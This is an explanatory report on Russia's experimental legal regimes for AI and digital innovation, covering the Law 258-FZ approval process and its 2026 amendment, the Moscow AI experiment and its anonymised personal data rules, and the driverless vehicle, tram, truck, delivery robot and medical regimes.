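# Russia's experimental legal regimes for AI: the Moscow experiment and the federal regulatory sandboxes

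## How a Russian experimental legal regime works

An experimental legal regime (экспериментальный правовой режим, or ЭПР) lets named companies or public bodies in Russia test an innovation for a limited period under special rules that replace or supplement ordinary law. Russia has had a legal basis for such regimes since 2020 and has used them for driverless vehicles, drones, medicine and public services.

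Many ordinary laws are written on the assumption that a person will fill a particular role. If traffic law requires a licensed driver behind the wheel, a self-driving lorry is illegal however well it drives. If health law requires a doctor to examine the patient in a clinic, remote examination is prohibited before anyone has compared the two. Legislators want evidence before they change such rules, but developers cannot collect it while the rules stand. An experimental regime lifts the rule for a few participants and leaves it in force for everyone else.

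This kind of supervised, time-limited test is known internationally as a regulatory sandbox. The best-known model is the one Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened for financial firms in 2016. The Authority alone admits firms and can relax its own rules, but it cannot waive an Act of Parliament. In Russia, the federal government or, in finance, the central bank sets up each regime by a separate act. Under certain conditions, that act can change how federal statutes apply. At the end of the regime, officials must decide whether its special rules should become ordinary law.

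In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. One of its tasks is to create a comprehensive system of legal rules for AI, according to *Одобрен закон, совершенствующий механизмы применения экспериментальных правовых режимов и расширение их возможностей*, published by the upper house of parliament (Совет Федерации). Two experimental laws followed in 2020. Law 123-FZ set up a single experiment, for AI in Moscow, starting that July. Law 258-FZ, which Putin signed on 31 July, created a procedure for the government to set up any number of regimes anywhere in the country. Regions may also set up their own regimes, within the limits of their powers. The law's full title was *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (2020), "On experimental legal regimes in the field of digital innovation", but parliament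 has since changed the last phrase to "digital and technological innovation".

### General and special regulation

Law 258-FZ distinguishes between general and special regulation. General regulation is the ordinary binding law in force on the day a regime starts. Special regulation departs from that law and binds only the regime's participants, for a set term and usually in a set territory. A document called the programme contains the special rules. The government approves the programme, except in the financial market, where the Bank of Russia, the central bank, approves it.

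The company or public body that carries out the tested activity is the subject of the regime. Its passengers, patients or customers also count as participants. Under Article 19, the subject must tell them in advance how the special rules differ from the ordinary ones, and anyone who then goes ahead has legally consented to the special rules. If the test concerns a public service, the notice must also explain how to get the same service outside the experiment.

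The programme is a government act, which ranks below federal statutes in Russian law. The government can therefore exempt a regime's participants from its own decrees, but it cannot exempt them from a statute on its own authority. For this reason, Article 5 allows a programme to change or exclude a statutory provision only where the statute expressly permits it.

When Law 258-FZ took effect in late January 2021, the main transport statutes contained no such permissions. Parliament added them that July in a companion act, Law 331-FZ (Russian Federation, *О внесении изменений в отдельные законодательные акты Российской Федерации*, 2021). After many of the requirements in existing statutes, the act inserts a sentence allowing a programme to change or exclude that requirement for participants in a regime. In the 1995 road safety law, these sentences now follow the requirements on making, operating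 and inspecting vehicles, drivers' medical fitness, the right to drive and driver training. In the Air Code, they follow provisions on certification and airworthiness. Law 331-FZ also lets a programme refine the definitions in the road safety law, which matters when the word "driver" is the obstacle.

A programme for driverless cars can waive the driving licence requirement because the article on licences now allows it. If a statute has no such provision, its requirements still apply inside the regime, even if every ministry involved wants them removed. Parliament therefore controls which statutes the executive may vary, and a technology blocked by any other statute has to wait for another bill.

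### Who can propose a regime, and for what

Law 258-FZ lists eight fields:

- medicine and pharmacy
- vehicles and transport, including drones
- agriculture
- the financial market
- distance selling
- construction and the running of buildings
- public services and other functions of public bodies
- industry

The government can add more. The innovation must also use a technology on a list approved by the government or, for finance, kept by the Bank of Russia. Article 5 excludes activities with a high risk of damaging the vital interests of people, society or the state, including those involving state secrets, the security of critical information infrastructure, and goods whose sale the law restricts or bans. A regime cannot be grounds for tax breaks.

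A company, a sole trader or a state body can propose a regime, and a local authority can do so for public services. Commercial proposers have to pass a background check:

- Their unpaid taxes may not exceed a quarter of the book value of their assets.
- Their directors may not have criminal records.
- They may not be in liquidation, reorganisation or bankruptcy proceedings.
- Foreign companies may not apply, and neither may Russian companies in which firms registered in offshore havens hold half the capital or more.

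A proposer must also satisfy whatever entry requirements it wants the programme to set for others.

The proposal comes with a draft of the programme, so the party that wants the exemption writes the first version of the rules. Article 6, as it stood until June 2026, then set four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- General regulation contains requirements, bans or restrictions that make the innovation impossible or seriously hinder it (the legal barrier condition).
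- The technology is ready for use, or needs technical or organisational preparation before use.
- The regime should achieve at least one of the law's stated aims, among them competition, better or more accessible goods and services, more effective administration and the improvement of general regulation.
- The proposal contains a reasoned assessment of the risks to life, health, property, defence and other protected interests, with measures to reduce them.

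### From proposal to decision

Several bodies examine the proposal. The law gives the central role to an "authorised body", and the Ministry of Economic Development fills it. A second ministry, the one that makes policy in the field concerned, gives an opinion on the substance and has to agree it with any other federal agency whose powers the test touches. An organisation representing business, which the government designates, gives an opinion as well. So does the regional government if the regime is to run in one region only, after taking account of the regional legislature's position. The text of July 2021 sets these limits for a proposal that nobody contests:

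| Step | Limit in working days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry of Economic Development checks the proposal and the proposer | 15 | 15 |
| The ministry in charge, the business organisation and the region give opinions | 25 | 40 |
| The Ministry of Economic Development assesses the proposal and adds its own conclusion | 15 | 55 |
| The government considers the proposal | 30 | 85 |
| The regime starts, unless the government sets another date | 20 | 105 |

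Eighty-five working days is 17 weeks, and the full 105 is 21 weeks. The process can take longer in practice, because the 30 days cover the government's consideration and the law sets no separate deadline for issuing the act.

Each opinion must state whether the regime is possible, possible with corrections, or impossible. If the two ministries and the region all find it impossible, the proposal fails. If they all ask for corrections, the proposer may revise the text and submit it again from the start. If they all approve, the proposal goes to the government. The business organisation also gives an opinion, but only the conclusions of the ministries and the region determine what happens next.

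If the parties disagree about a proposal, it goes to a coordinating body that the government appoints to settle such disputes. The body has 30 working days to reconcile them and refuses the regime if it cannot. It can also settle the dispute on condition that the proposer makes changes. The proposer then has 15 working days to make them, and the body has another 30 to check them. A proposal that follows this path can wait a total of 130 working days before the government considers it.

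Putin has criticised this kind of paperwork in general terms. Парламентская газета's *Путин* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he called for a special regime in the Far East from 1 January 2027, so that developers could test drones, industrial robots and medical AI without going from office to office to collect approvals. He did not specify whether that regime would run under Law 258-FZ.

### What a programme fixes

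A single government act sets up the regime and approves its programme. Under Article 10, the programme states how long the regime lasts and where it applies, who its subjects are and whether others may join. It identifies the provisions of general regulation that do not apply and those that participants must obey instead. It also makes the risk-reducing measures compulsory, names the agency that supervises the test, defines minor and gross violations, specifies what may happen to products made during the experiment, and sets the indicators for judging the regime afterwards. The boundaries can be narrow. For example, a decree of 19 June 2026 allows driverless mining machines for three years at two named deposits, one in Buryatia and one in Chukotka, according to Парламентская газета's *Законы, вступающие в силу с 27 июня* (2026).

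Companies that missed the first round can apply to the ministry in charge, which has 30 working days to prepare an amendment adding them to the programme or to refuse with reasons. A programme may allow a simpler way to join. Letting companies join later matters for competition, because the original subjects would otherwise have a freedom that their rivals lack.

Once the programme is in force, the government cannot change it at will. Article 15 requires a joint proposal from both ministries, the business organisation and the subject at least two months before the regime expires. They must show that the regime will miss its aims because of force majeure or a substantial change of circumstances. This protects a company that has invested in a test if officials change their minds, but it also makes it slow to correct a programme whose drafters made wrong assumptions.

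### Suspension, closure and the final verdict

A subject loses its status if it commits more than two violations of the programme in a calendar year, or more than one gross violation, or if it gave false information to join. It can challenge the decision in court. The government may also suspend the whole regime for up to three months if a new federal law changes its conditions, if the public register has listed no subjects or applications for three consecutive months, or on grounds listed in the programme. Subjects must stop the tested activity during a suspension, and that time does not count towards the regime's term.

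Early closure follows if a federal law ends the regime. The government may also close it when:

- the register shows no subjects for six months
- the test reveals unforeseen risks to people, property, the state or infrastructure that the subject cannot remove in the time left
- officials find violations of rights or harm to state interests
- a subject asks for closure and the return to ordinary law would not damage the other participants

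For a regime that runs its course, evaluation begins before the end. Subjects submit their reports at least 70 working days before expiry, or 25 if the regime lasts a year or less. The Ministry of Economic Development then has 30 working days to write a consolidated report against the programme's indicators, with the ministry in charge, the business organisation, outside experts and a public discussion. The report must reach one of three verdicts:

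- The special rules can become general regulation.
- They can become general regulation after changes.
- They should not become general regulation.

If the three official evaluators disagree, the coordinating body chooses between their verdicts. After a favourable verdict, the Ministry of Economic Development proposes changes to the general rules. The government then either agrees that the rules need changing or extends the regime by one year for subjects that fulfilled the programme. If it agrees, the regime continues until the new rules take effect, but for no more than a year. A year is plenty of time to amend a decree, but a statute has to pass both houses of parliament, so a company's regime could end before the new law takes effect unless the government arranges a transitional period.

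First Deputy Economy Minister Maxim Kolesnikov told senators in July 2026 that an experiment that meets all its indicators leads to a decision to change the underlying rules. Парламентская газета's *Комитет Совфеда рассмотрел доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026) reports that the first completed regime, on personal medical assistants, had produced such a decision. Much therefore depends on the indicators, which is a weakness because the proposer drafts the programme that contains them and the final evaluation starts from the subjects' own reports. Continuous monitoring by the two ministries and the business organisation is the main check on both.

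### The 2026 amendment

Three senators, Andrei Yatskin, Andrei Klishas and Artem Sheikin, wrote bill 1158700-8, which made the most visible change to this system. It reached the State Duma, the lower house, in February 2026 and passed its first reading in April, according to Sostav.ru's *Госдума приняла закон, упрощающий запуск экспериментов с ИИ* (2026). The Duma adopted it on 10 June and the Federation Council approved it on 17 June. The state news agency РИА Новости reported Putin's signature on 26 June in *Путин подписал закон о внедрении экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026). The law took effect on publication.

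The amendment removes the legal barrier condition and widens the definition of special regulation to cover relations that general regulation does not address. The Federation Council notes that it also makes developing general regulation one of the aims of a regime. The maximum term rises from three years to five. A subject can now leave a regime by making a reasoned request. The 2021 text let a subject propose closing the whole regime but did not list its own request as a ground for ending its status.

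The argument for dropping the barrier condition is that Russia had no statute on AI, so developers often could not point to a provision that stood in their way. According to the bill's explanatory note, as summarised in РАПСИ's *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера* (2026), plans for driverless ground vehicles at airports and for the exchange of industrial data, for example, failed to become regimes for this reason. Maxim Topilin, who chairs the Duma's committee on economic policy, argued in ПРАЙМ's *Госдума упростила внедрение экспериментальных режимов в цифровой сфере* (2026) that the condition had confined AI testing to narrow fields with settled rules. In a post for Совет Федерации, Sheikin made the same point about fields where technology moves faster than legislation.

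The record partly fits this account. All 19 regimes that РАПСИ counted by June 2026 were in aviation, road transport, medicine or public services, which are all heavily regulated. But construction is just as heavily regulated and has been eligible since 2020, and it had no regimes. Something other than the barrier condition was keeping proposals away, and the amendment will not remove that obstacle.

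The old condition also had merits. It made the proposer name the rule that stood in the way, so the ministries had a claim to check and the final evaluation had to decide whether to keep or change that rule. It also supported the principle, still in Article 4 in 2021, that a regime should depart from general regulation as little as possible. Where no rule forbids an activity, a private company can usually carry it out without a regime. In such a case, a regime adds certainty and obligations. The programme becomes a first draft of regulation, which the government writes for a handful of named companies in a field where parliament has not yet legislated. That may be a sensible way to learn what a future statute should contain, but it also lets the executive, and the companies whose drafts it works from, shape the rules before parliament does.

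The argument for five years rests on experience with extensions. РАПСИ, citing the authors' figures, reported that the government had extended six of seven programmes nearing their end and was preparing two further extensions. Topilin added that a longer term would spare everyone the work of repeated renewals. The figures show that three years was rarely enough, but not that the tests themselves needed longer, because the law also provides for extending a regime while officials are still rewriting the general rules. Where that causes the delay, a five-year limit also gives officials more time and makes the subjects' competitors wait longer for the same freedom.

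The legal gap that justified the amendment narrowed almost at once. On 27 July 2026, Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported that Putin had signed a law on large fundamental AI models, defined partly as having at least one billion parameters. Developers of such models now face general regulation, and the rule in Article 5 lets a programme set aside a provision of the new law only if that law permits it.

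## The Moscow AI experiment and access to personal data

Law 123-FZ of 24 April 2020 set up Moscow's AI experiment. It opened a register to any qualifying AI firm in the city and left the detailed rules to the Moscow government, whereas the federal regimes exempt named companies from named rules. The law also amended the federal personal data law so that registered firms could work with anonymised data about residents.

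### How the experiment worked

The law defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and reaching decisions without a predefined algorithm, and produce results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. It covers computer vision, language processing, speech recognition and synthesis, decision-making systems and other emerging methods, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Russia's New Law Encourages Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies in Moscow* (2020). The federal law on large AI models that the Duma passed in July 2026 defines AI in very similar wording, but adds explicitly that the results may exceed human ones. АГН Москва's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) reproduces this definition.

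The experiment was to run for five years from 1 July 2020. Its main purpose was to examine how AI works in practice and which parts of the economy and social life need it, according to Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*. The law firm CMS set out the conditions for joining in the Association of European Businesses' *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*. A company or sole trader had to:

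- be registered in Moscow
- develop, introduce or sell AI technologies, or goods and services based on them
- have no outstanding convictions for economic crimes or for other crimes of medium or greater gravity (for a company, this applied to its directors and board members)

An applicant that met these conditions could join the register of participants. Unlike applicants for a federal regime before 2026, it did not have to identify a law that impeded it.

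The Moscow government received the power to set the conditions and procedures for developing and introducing AI and for using its results. It used this power to issue a decree on how the experiment would run in the city. A coordination council was to plan and monitor the experiment and then advise the federal government on whether to change Russian law. The city approved the council's rules five months into the experiment, in decree 2135-PP of 3 December 2020, which *Experimental legal regime in order to create the necessary conditions* lists among its sources.

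A federal programme lists its exemptions under Article 10 of Law 258-FZ, so a competitor or a passenger can see what a company is exempt from by reading one government act. In Moscow, the exemptions are in city regulations that apply to a changing list of firms. A city decree also cannot override a federal statute, and the title of Law 123-FZ mentions amendments to only two articles of one statute, the personal data law. Access to data was therefore probably the main legal advantage of joining the register.

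### The original data rules

Anonymised personal data have been altered so that nobody can link them to a person without additional information. Russian law still treats them as personal data, because someone who has that information can link them to that person again. An organisation therefore needs a legal ground for using them, such as the person's consent.

Law 123-FZ created a legal ground for processing data without consent. Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* (2020) describes two changes to the personal data law. A new clause 9.1 in Article 6 permits the processing of anonymised data to make state or municipal administration more effective, and for other purposes set out in Law 123-FZ. A change to Article 10, which covers sensitive categories of data, permits the processing of anonymised health data to make administration more effective.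 This purpose is broad and could cover both a hospital scheduling system and software that tracks people through the metro.

In return, the law allowed the data to pass only to participants in the experiment, who had to store them in Moscow. The city was to set the detailed processing conditions with the approval of the federal communications ministry. The Association of European Businesses notes that the city could also decide when and how the owners of cameras in Moscow should hand over their footage. CMS expected some firms working on face recognition to participate.

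Gowling WLG criticised the storage rule as obscure, because companies commonly keep and process data through cloud services. It also listed questions that the law had left open:

- where the data would be stored and how they would be erased
- how the authorities would protect residents' privacy
- who would be liable if anonymisation failed

Keeping data in Moscow may make inspection easier, but it does not make poorly anonymised records harder to trace to a person. The third question matters most for residents because the arrangement relies on anonymisation instead of their consent.

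Some members of the public and politicians shared these concerns. A bill in the Duma proposed postponing Law 123-FZ until July 2025, when the experiment was due to end. Its explanatory note said that tracking and face recognition systems caused serious and legitimate concern among citizens. According to Gowling WLG, the bill drew negative comments at its first reading. The law took effect on schedule.

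Belikova, a law professor in Moscow, gives a more favourable assessment in *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia (the Example of Moscow)*. She sees the changes to data law as a consequence of the move to a "data economy", and concludes that citizens' concerns and prejudices considerably reduce the benefits of AI and may need separate attention. But Gowling WLG's questions about erasure and liability concern gaps in the rules, which reassuring the public would not fill.

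### Anonymised data in federal regimes

In July 2021, parliament gave federal regimes their own data rules by adding clause 13.1 to Article 10 of Law 258-FZ. If a regime involves anonymised personal data, its programme must set out how the data will be anonymised and processed. The regime's subject may not pass the data to anyone else. A subject that loses its status may no longer process the data and must destroy what it holds, using certified software and following a procedure set by the ministry responsible for information technology.

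These rules are stricter than Moscow's on data sharing, because Law 123-FZ allowed participants in the experiment to receive data. They are also more specific, since a programme for medical software can prescribe one method of anonymisation and a programme for lorries another, whereas the Moscow government was to set conditions for participants in general. However, clause 13.1 does not require data to be stored in a particular city.

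The Moscow experiment and the federal regimes rely on the same exceptions in the personal data law. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) explains that participants in the federal regimes can process anonymised data without consent under clause 9.1 of Article 6 and part 2.1 of Article 10. The Moscow experiment therefore changed data law for the whole country, and its most lasting effect may be an exception that companies outside Moscow also use.

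### Regional data sets under Law 233-FZ

Law 233-FZ, signed on 8 August 2024, changed how developers access the data. Under clause 13.1, a company may hold anonymised data but must destroy them when it leaves the regime. Under 233-FZ, the state gathers anonymised data in its own information system, where approved users work with them. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2025.

The law set up two parallel systems. The federal one operates under Article 13.1 of the personal data law, which is unrelated to clause 13.1 of Law 258-FZ. Moscow's operates under a new Article 6.1 of Law 123-FZ and produces regional data sets, which are grouped collections of anonymised personal data.

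| | Moscow system | Federal system |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The Moscow government, by deciding to form regional data sets | The Ministry of Digital Development, by sending a request |
| Who supplies the data | State and municipal bodies and organisations they control | Any organisation that processes personal data |
| Face images and voice recordings | Allowed without consent if the person has received notice and has not objected | The ministry cannot demand biometric data directly, but can request data from Moscow's system after anonymisation |

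Denuo's *Russia introduces law on anonymised datasets* (2024) sets out the federal system's rules on access. State and municipal bodies can use the data immediately, while businesses must wait until a year after the data were submitted. A company must be on the register of personal data operators and be controlled by the Russian state or by Russian citizens with no other nationality. Individual users may not hold foreign citizenship, and a record of certain computer crimes also bars access. Nobody may copy or remove a data set from the system. The system excludes sensitive categories such as health and ethnicity, although DataGuidance's *Russia* notes an exception for data that people have made public themselves.

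The government sets the method of anonymisation together with the FSB, the domestic security service. An agency with its own interest in identifying people therefore helps decide how hard it should be to identify them from the anonymised data.

### The route of one face image

*Legal Regulation of the Processing and Use of Faces and Voices* (2025), by Artem Olifirenko, a data protection specialist and law student, traces the route of a photograph that a Moscow city body takes of a resident while providing a public service. His account combines Article 6.1 with federal rules, including government drafts from early 2025 that may have changed before adoption.

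1. **Notice.** The resident must receive notice that the image may be used. The city body does not need prior consent.
2. **Objection.** If the resident objects, the body cannot use this exception, and the rules require destruction of the data. If the resident does not reply, the process continues.
3. **Anonymisation.** The body alters the data by an approved method and confirms that nobody can restore the link to the resident. The federal draft also requires it to keep identifying and anonymised data apart, encrypt them and log access.
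4. **Transfer.** The body sends the result to the regional information system. The federal ministry can then request anonymised data from that system for its own platform.
5. **Grouping.** Officials combine the record with others by features such as district, age or sex. The resulting set must not reveal whom a record describes.
6. **Access.** A developer who passes the checks works with the set inside the state system. The developer can take away results, including a trained model, but not the underlying records.

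The access rules in the last step come mainly from the federal system. Denuo describes the one-year wait for businesses only as part of that system, so it may not apply to a developer using Moscow's regional data sets. According to Olifirenko, the user instructions for the federal platform did not yet describe this closed form of access as of May 2025.

Commentators also differ on when anonymisation takes place. Olifirenko and DataGuidance say it happens before data is transferred to the regional system. But Denuo explains that the federal ministry can request Moscow's data only after anonymisation because the regional system may contain biometric data. This suggests that the system could store recognisable faces or voices before they are anonymised. A leak of recognisable faces would be far more serious for residents than a leak of anonymised records.

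The right to object is useful only to residents who see and understand the notice, because those who miss or misunderstand it are treated the same as those who have no objection. Residents must therefore respond if they object, whereas a consent requirement would leave the city to persuade them to agree.

### Can a trained model identify people again?

A person's face identifies them even after their name is removed from a photograph, so anonymising the data requires altering them more deeply. Olifirenko describes training models on numerical representations of features, without access to individual records. His main objection is that a model trained this way may still retain enough about a person's face, voice or behaviour to identify them.

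The rules Olifirenko examined mostly control the data before training. They require approved anonymisation but do not require testing whether the finished model can reveal identities. An attacker can use a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data, a known risk called model inversion. A model might also recognise people indirectly, for example by grouping distinctive patterns of speech. Olifirenko argues that a leak of the model's parameters could then do as much damage as a leak of the original personal data.

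Some existing rules address this risk. Users may not process regional data sets if this could harm people's lives, health, rights or legitimate interests. Olifirenko adds that they may not pass the results to foreign entities or process a model further in ways that could re-identify people. These bans let the authorities act against misuse, but they do not help anyone find out whether a model can identify people before it goes into use.

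He proposes that the Ministry of Digital Development fill the gap with an order containing four safeguards:

- **Classification.** Developers would have to declare whether a model retains individual features or could reconstruct identities. Such models would face limits on their use.
- **Testing.** Each model would undergo tests for re-identification before and after release, with a report to the regulator.
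- **Purpose limits.** Developers would state the purpose of training in advance. Without individual consent, they could not use the models for targeted advertising, commercial profiling or judging a person's trustworthiness.
- **Accredited computing environments.** Training would take place only in systems that block access to the source data, log all operations and undergo an audit every quarter.

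Olifirenko argues from legal texts and does not report a case in which someone identified a Moscow resident from a model. Even so, testing the finished model is the most direct answer to his objection, because the model is what leaves the protected system. His last safeguard, a ban on extracting a model's parameters from the accredited environment, would prevent leaks, but a company could then use its model only inside that environment, which would make the data much less valuable for commercial products.

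### Whether the experiment continued

The experiment's original term ended on 1 July 2025, and it is unclear whether parliament extended it. Article 6.1 took effect two months later, so parliament must have expected at least part of Law 123-FZ to remain in force. The law's amended title mentions the rules on regional data sets separately from the experiment, which suggests that the rules may operate without it. But Denuo describes regional data sets as part of the existing experiment. If so, the experiment would have needed an extension. Neznamov and colleagues, who consulted some of their sources in July 2025, still describe participants' access to data in the present tense but do not mention an extension.

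If the term did expire, firms on the register would have lost their special status. The exceptions in Articles 6 and 10 would have remained in force, because they are part of the personal data law and federal regimes also depend on them. It is less certain that Article 6.1 would have remained in force, but its starting date makes little sense unless it was meant to apply after July 2025.

### The missing results

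There is very little evidence of what the experiment achieved. No information has come to light about how many firms joined the register, what they tested or what data they received. No official evaluation or proposals from the coordination council have surfaced either. It is also unclear whether Moscow has formed any regional data sets since September 2025.

Neznamov and colleagues, who work at Sberbank, a major Russian bank, describe the experiment mainly by its aims. They write that participants have access to anonymised data, and that products with a proven benefit will become mandatory in Moscow and spread to other regions. They do not name a product that has reached that stage, although the original five-year term had ended by the time their article appeared.

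City officials cite much larger numbers for AI in Moscow as a whole. In October 2026 Alexei Shaposhnikov, the speaker of the city parliament, said that Moscow had completed more than 130 AI projects in construction, transport, medicine and other fields. He added that the city had developed and tested over 200 medical AI services and brought about 70 into clinical use, according to Парламентская газета's *В Москве реализовали более 130 проектов с использованием ИИ* (2026). The article does not link any of these projects to Law 123-FZ, and a city can buy or build AI under ordinary law, so the totals do not show what the special rules contributed.

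Shaposhnikov has also proposed extending Moscow's successful sandbox practices to the whole country. Парламентская газета's *Искусственный интеллект в Москве* (2026) reported in November that six experimental regimes were operating in the city, mostly for driverless transport. The driverless taxi tests run under Law 258-FZ, so their results are not evidence for the register or the data rules of Law 123-FZ.

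## Driverless vehicles and other regimes in use

More public information is available about the federal regimes than about the Moscow register. In July 2026 First Deputy Economy Minister Maxim Kolesnikov told senators that 19 federal regimes had operated during 2025, including one that was complete. More than 250 companies and sole traders were testing technologies under them. More than 250,000 people had taken part, for example by riding in a driverless taxi or using telemedicine, Парламентская газета reported.

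The ministry sorts the regimes into four groups: medicine, public services, driverless ground vehicles and unmanned aircraft. The government added at least two more regimes in 2026, for mining machines in June and delivery robots in September, which brings the total to at least 21.

Kolesnikov's figures combine AI with other digital technologies, so the total is an upper limit on the number of AI experiments. A driverless taxi needs AI to recognise pedestrians and choose a path, but a device that sends a patient's blood pressure to a clinic may not use any. The participant count is also broad, since it includes anyone who took a single taxi ride.

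### The driverless vehicle programmes

Under Russian law, a driverless car, truck or tram is a "highly automated vehicle". Government Decree No. 309 of 9 March 2022 set up a regime for operating such vehicles, and Moscow's driverless taxis run under it. Decree No. 1849 of 17 October 2022 set up another for trucks on the M-11 Neva, the toll motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. Moscow's driverless tram also runs under an experimental regime, which the city initiated.

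Developers helped write these rules. Russia's economy ministry (Минэкономразвития России) circulated a draft government decree along with a proposal from Sber Automotive Technologies and its partners to carry freight, passengers and baggage in several regions. The company, which now trades as Navio, is one of Russia's main developers of driverless trucks.

A driverless truck conflicts with several ordinary rules, including those on licences, driver training and vehicle inspection. Law 331-FZ allows a programme to vary these rules, and the programme can instead require test staff on board, remote control and a minimum distance at each stage.

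The Moscow tram shows how this works in practice. Its operator, Московский метрополитен, in *Беспилотный трамвай*, describes three stages:

1. **Driver in the cab.** In May 2024 the tram began running in city traffic without passengers. It had a driver on board and a system that duplicated the driver's actions.
2. **Passengers on board.** The operator then ran test trips on which passengers rated how smoothly the tram moved, braked and accelerated.
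3. **No driver.** In September 2025 regular passenger trips began in the Strogino district. An employee still rides in the cab or passenger area but has no driving duties.

Each stage adds one new risk. Passengers boarded only after the vehicles had run for months without them, and the driver left only after the test trips. An employee on board can also help passengers in an emergency, which a remote operator cannot easily do.

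In October 2026 the government extended the tram regime to Nizhny Novgorod and Yekaterinburg, alongside Moscow and St Petersburg. Российская газета's *Правительство расширило эксперимент по беспилотным трамваям* (2026) gives the distances that the programme requires in Sverdlovsk Oblast, the region around Yekaterinburg, during the experiment's third year:

| Who supervises the tram | First six months | Second six months |
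|---|---|---|
| A test driver in the cab | At least 3,000 km | At least 6,000 km |
| A remote operator, with an engineer on board | No minimum reported | At least 1,000 km |

These targets require the operator to run the tram, but they do not measure how well the tram drives itself. An operator could reach all three while staff repeatedly intervened to prevent collisions. A target for interventions per thousand kilometres would better show whether the tram can run safely without a driver.

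The rules for trucks have moved further towards allowing an empty cab. In November 2025 the government extended the truck regime until 2028 and added Bashkortostan, Perm Krai and Sverdlovsk Oblast, according to Business Magazine's *Pilot Project for Using Unmanned Trucks on Public Roads Extended Until 2028* (2025). The same decree allows trucks to travel with nobody in the cab from 2026, subject to additional requirements. No figures were found for how far trucks have travelled this way.

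### What the vehicle tests have achieved

Trucks account for most of the reported distance. Commercial runs on the M-11 began in summer 2023 with vehicles from Sber's company and the truck maker KAMAZ. According to www1.ru (2024), Deputy Transport Minister Dmitry Bakanov said that 14 trucks had covered about two million kilometres and carried about 220,000 cubic metres of cargo by May 2024. He expected the fleet to reach 93 trucks by 2026.

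*Искусственный интеллект в сфере транспорта и логистики*, a 2025 white paper from two industry associations, reports that 90 trucks had covered 9.7 million kilometres on the M-11 and the Central Ring Road around Moscow.

Figures for other vehicles are much smaller or less clear:

| Vehicles | Date of figure | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 trucks | May 2024 | About 2 million km and 220,000 cubic metres of cargo | Deputy transport minister |
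| 90 trucks | 2025 | 9.7 million km | Industry associations |
| Taxis | February 2025 | More than 92,000 trips | News site www1.ru |
| Moscow tram | Undated | More than 15,000 km | Tram operator |

The taxi figure comes from a www1.ru headline (2025) that does not show who counted the trips or whether a safety driver was on board.

The early cargo figures are at least consistent with each other. The M-11 is about 670 kilometres long, so two million kilometres is roughly 3,000 full-length one-way journeys. The cargo averages about 74 cubic metres per journey, a plausible load for a large articulated truck. This suggests that the trucks were hauling real cargo, as officials said, rather than driving empty to build up distance.

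The white paper describes its 9.7 million kilometres as driven without a driver at the wheel. The regime did not allow empty cabs until 2026, so someone must have been on board, presumably to supervise. The figure therefore shows that the system can drive long distances under supervision, but not how often the supervisor had to intervene.

Nearly all these figures come from organizations with an interest in the tests' success. Navio contributed to the white paper, and the transport ministry supported its preparation. The tram operator developed its own software and reports its own results. The distances may still be accurate, but an independent evaluator would also need records of accidents, interventions and near misses.

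The evidence is weakest on safety. According to the white paper, the trucks have proved safe and financially effective, but it gives no accident rate or cost per kilometre. The tram's operator reports that the vehicle broke no traffic rules during testing.

Even without an accident, 15,000 kilometres would be too short a distance to show that the tram is safe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the highest accident rate consistent with an accident-free record, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the distance travelled. For the tram, that is one accident per 5,000 kilometres, which would be alarming for public transport. For the trucks, 9.7 million kilometres without an accident would lower it to about one per 3.2 million. These estimates apply only if there were no accidents, and they describe the combined safety of the system and its supervisor.

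The economic evidence is also thin. The tram project's operator says the project does not aim for a lasting commercial profit, although it expects automation to reduce running costs. The project's development centre employs 140 people, so any savings will first have to cover the cost of a large research effort. Парламентская газета reports a government forecast that driverless vehicles could make up 50% of all vehicles on Russian roads by 2050, adding to economic output and reducing accidents. The current tests are too small to confirm this forecast.

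In August 2026 the transport ministry planned to extend driverless transport to five or six more regions, according to РИА Новости. The Moscow tram operator intended to equip 15 trams by the end of 2026 and two thirds of the city's fleet by 2030. On 4 November, Mayor Sergei Sobyanin announced plans to expand the driverless tram network before the end of the year, according to Вести's *В Госдуму внесен проект закона о движении беспилотных автомобилей* (2026).

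### Delivery robots and the move into new fields

The newest large regime covers delivery robots, small wheeled vehicles that carry parcels and food along pavements. In July 2026 the economy and transport ministries agreed draft rules for them, according to Коммерсантъ's *Новые законы роботехники* (2026). The draft covered 35 regions and included these rules:

- Robots may not travel faster than 25 km/h.
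- They may not use pavements less than a metre wide.
- They must slow down before pedestrian crossings and give way to pedestrians.
- They may enter buildings and use lifts.

The technology company Yandex already had more than 1,000 of these robots, so the regime mainly provides a common set of rules for an existing business. Parliament made this kind of use easier in June, when it removed the legal barrier condition. A city with hundreds of robots on its pavements does need speed limits and rules on giving way. But most pedestrians never chose to take part, and the requirement to notify participants does little for people who happen to meet a robot.

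The government approved the regime in September for three years. It covers territories including Moscow, St Petersburg, Tatarstan and Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea coast. By the end of the third year, the fleet could reach 12,000 robots and have travelled a combined 10.8 million kilometres, according to Вести. That is an average of only 900 kilometres per robot, probably because many would join late.

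In July the economy ministry proposed adding robotics, self-propelled machines and the bioeconomy to the list of fields where experimental regimes are permitted, Коммерсантъ reported. The first two would help developers of delivery robots and driverless airport vehicles. Adding the bioeconomy would allow tests in genetic engineering, where a mistake may be much harder to reverse.

### Medicine

The medical regimes test changes in patient care. The first federal regime to finish, "Personal medical assistants", tested remote monitoring, in which doctors follow a patient's health without an appointment for each measurement. Officials judged it successful and decided to change the rules so that patients could use remote monitoring. Parliamentary coverage of the decision omits how many patients took part, whether their health improved and which indicators the regime met.

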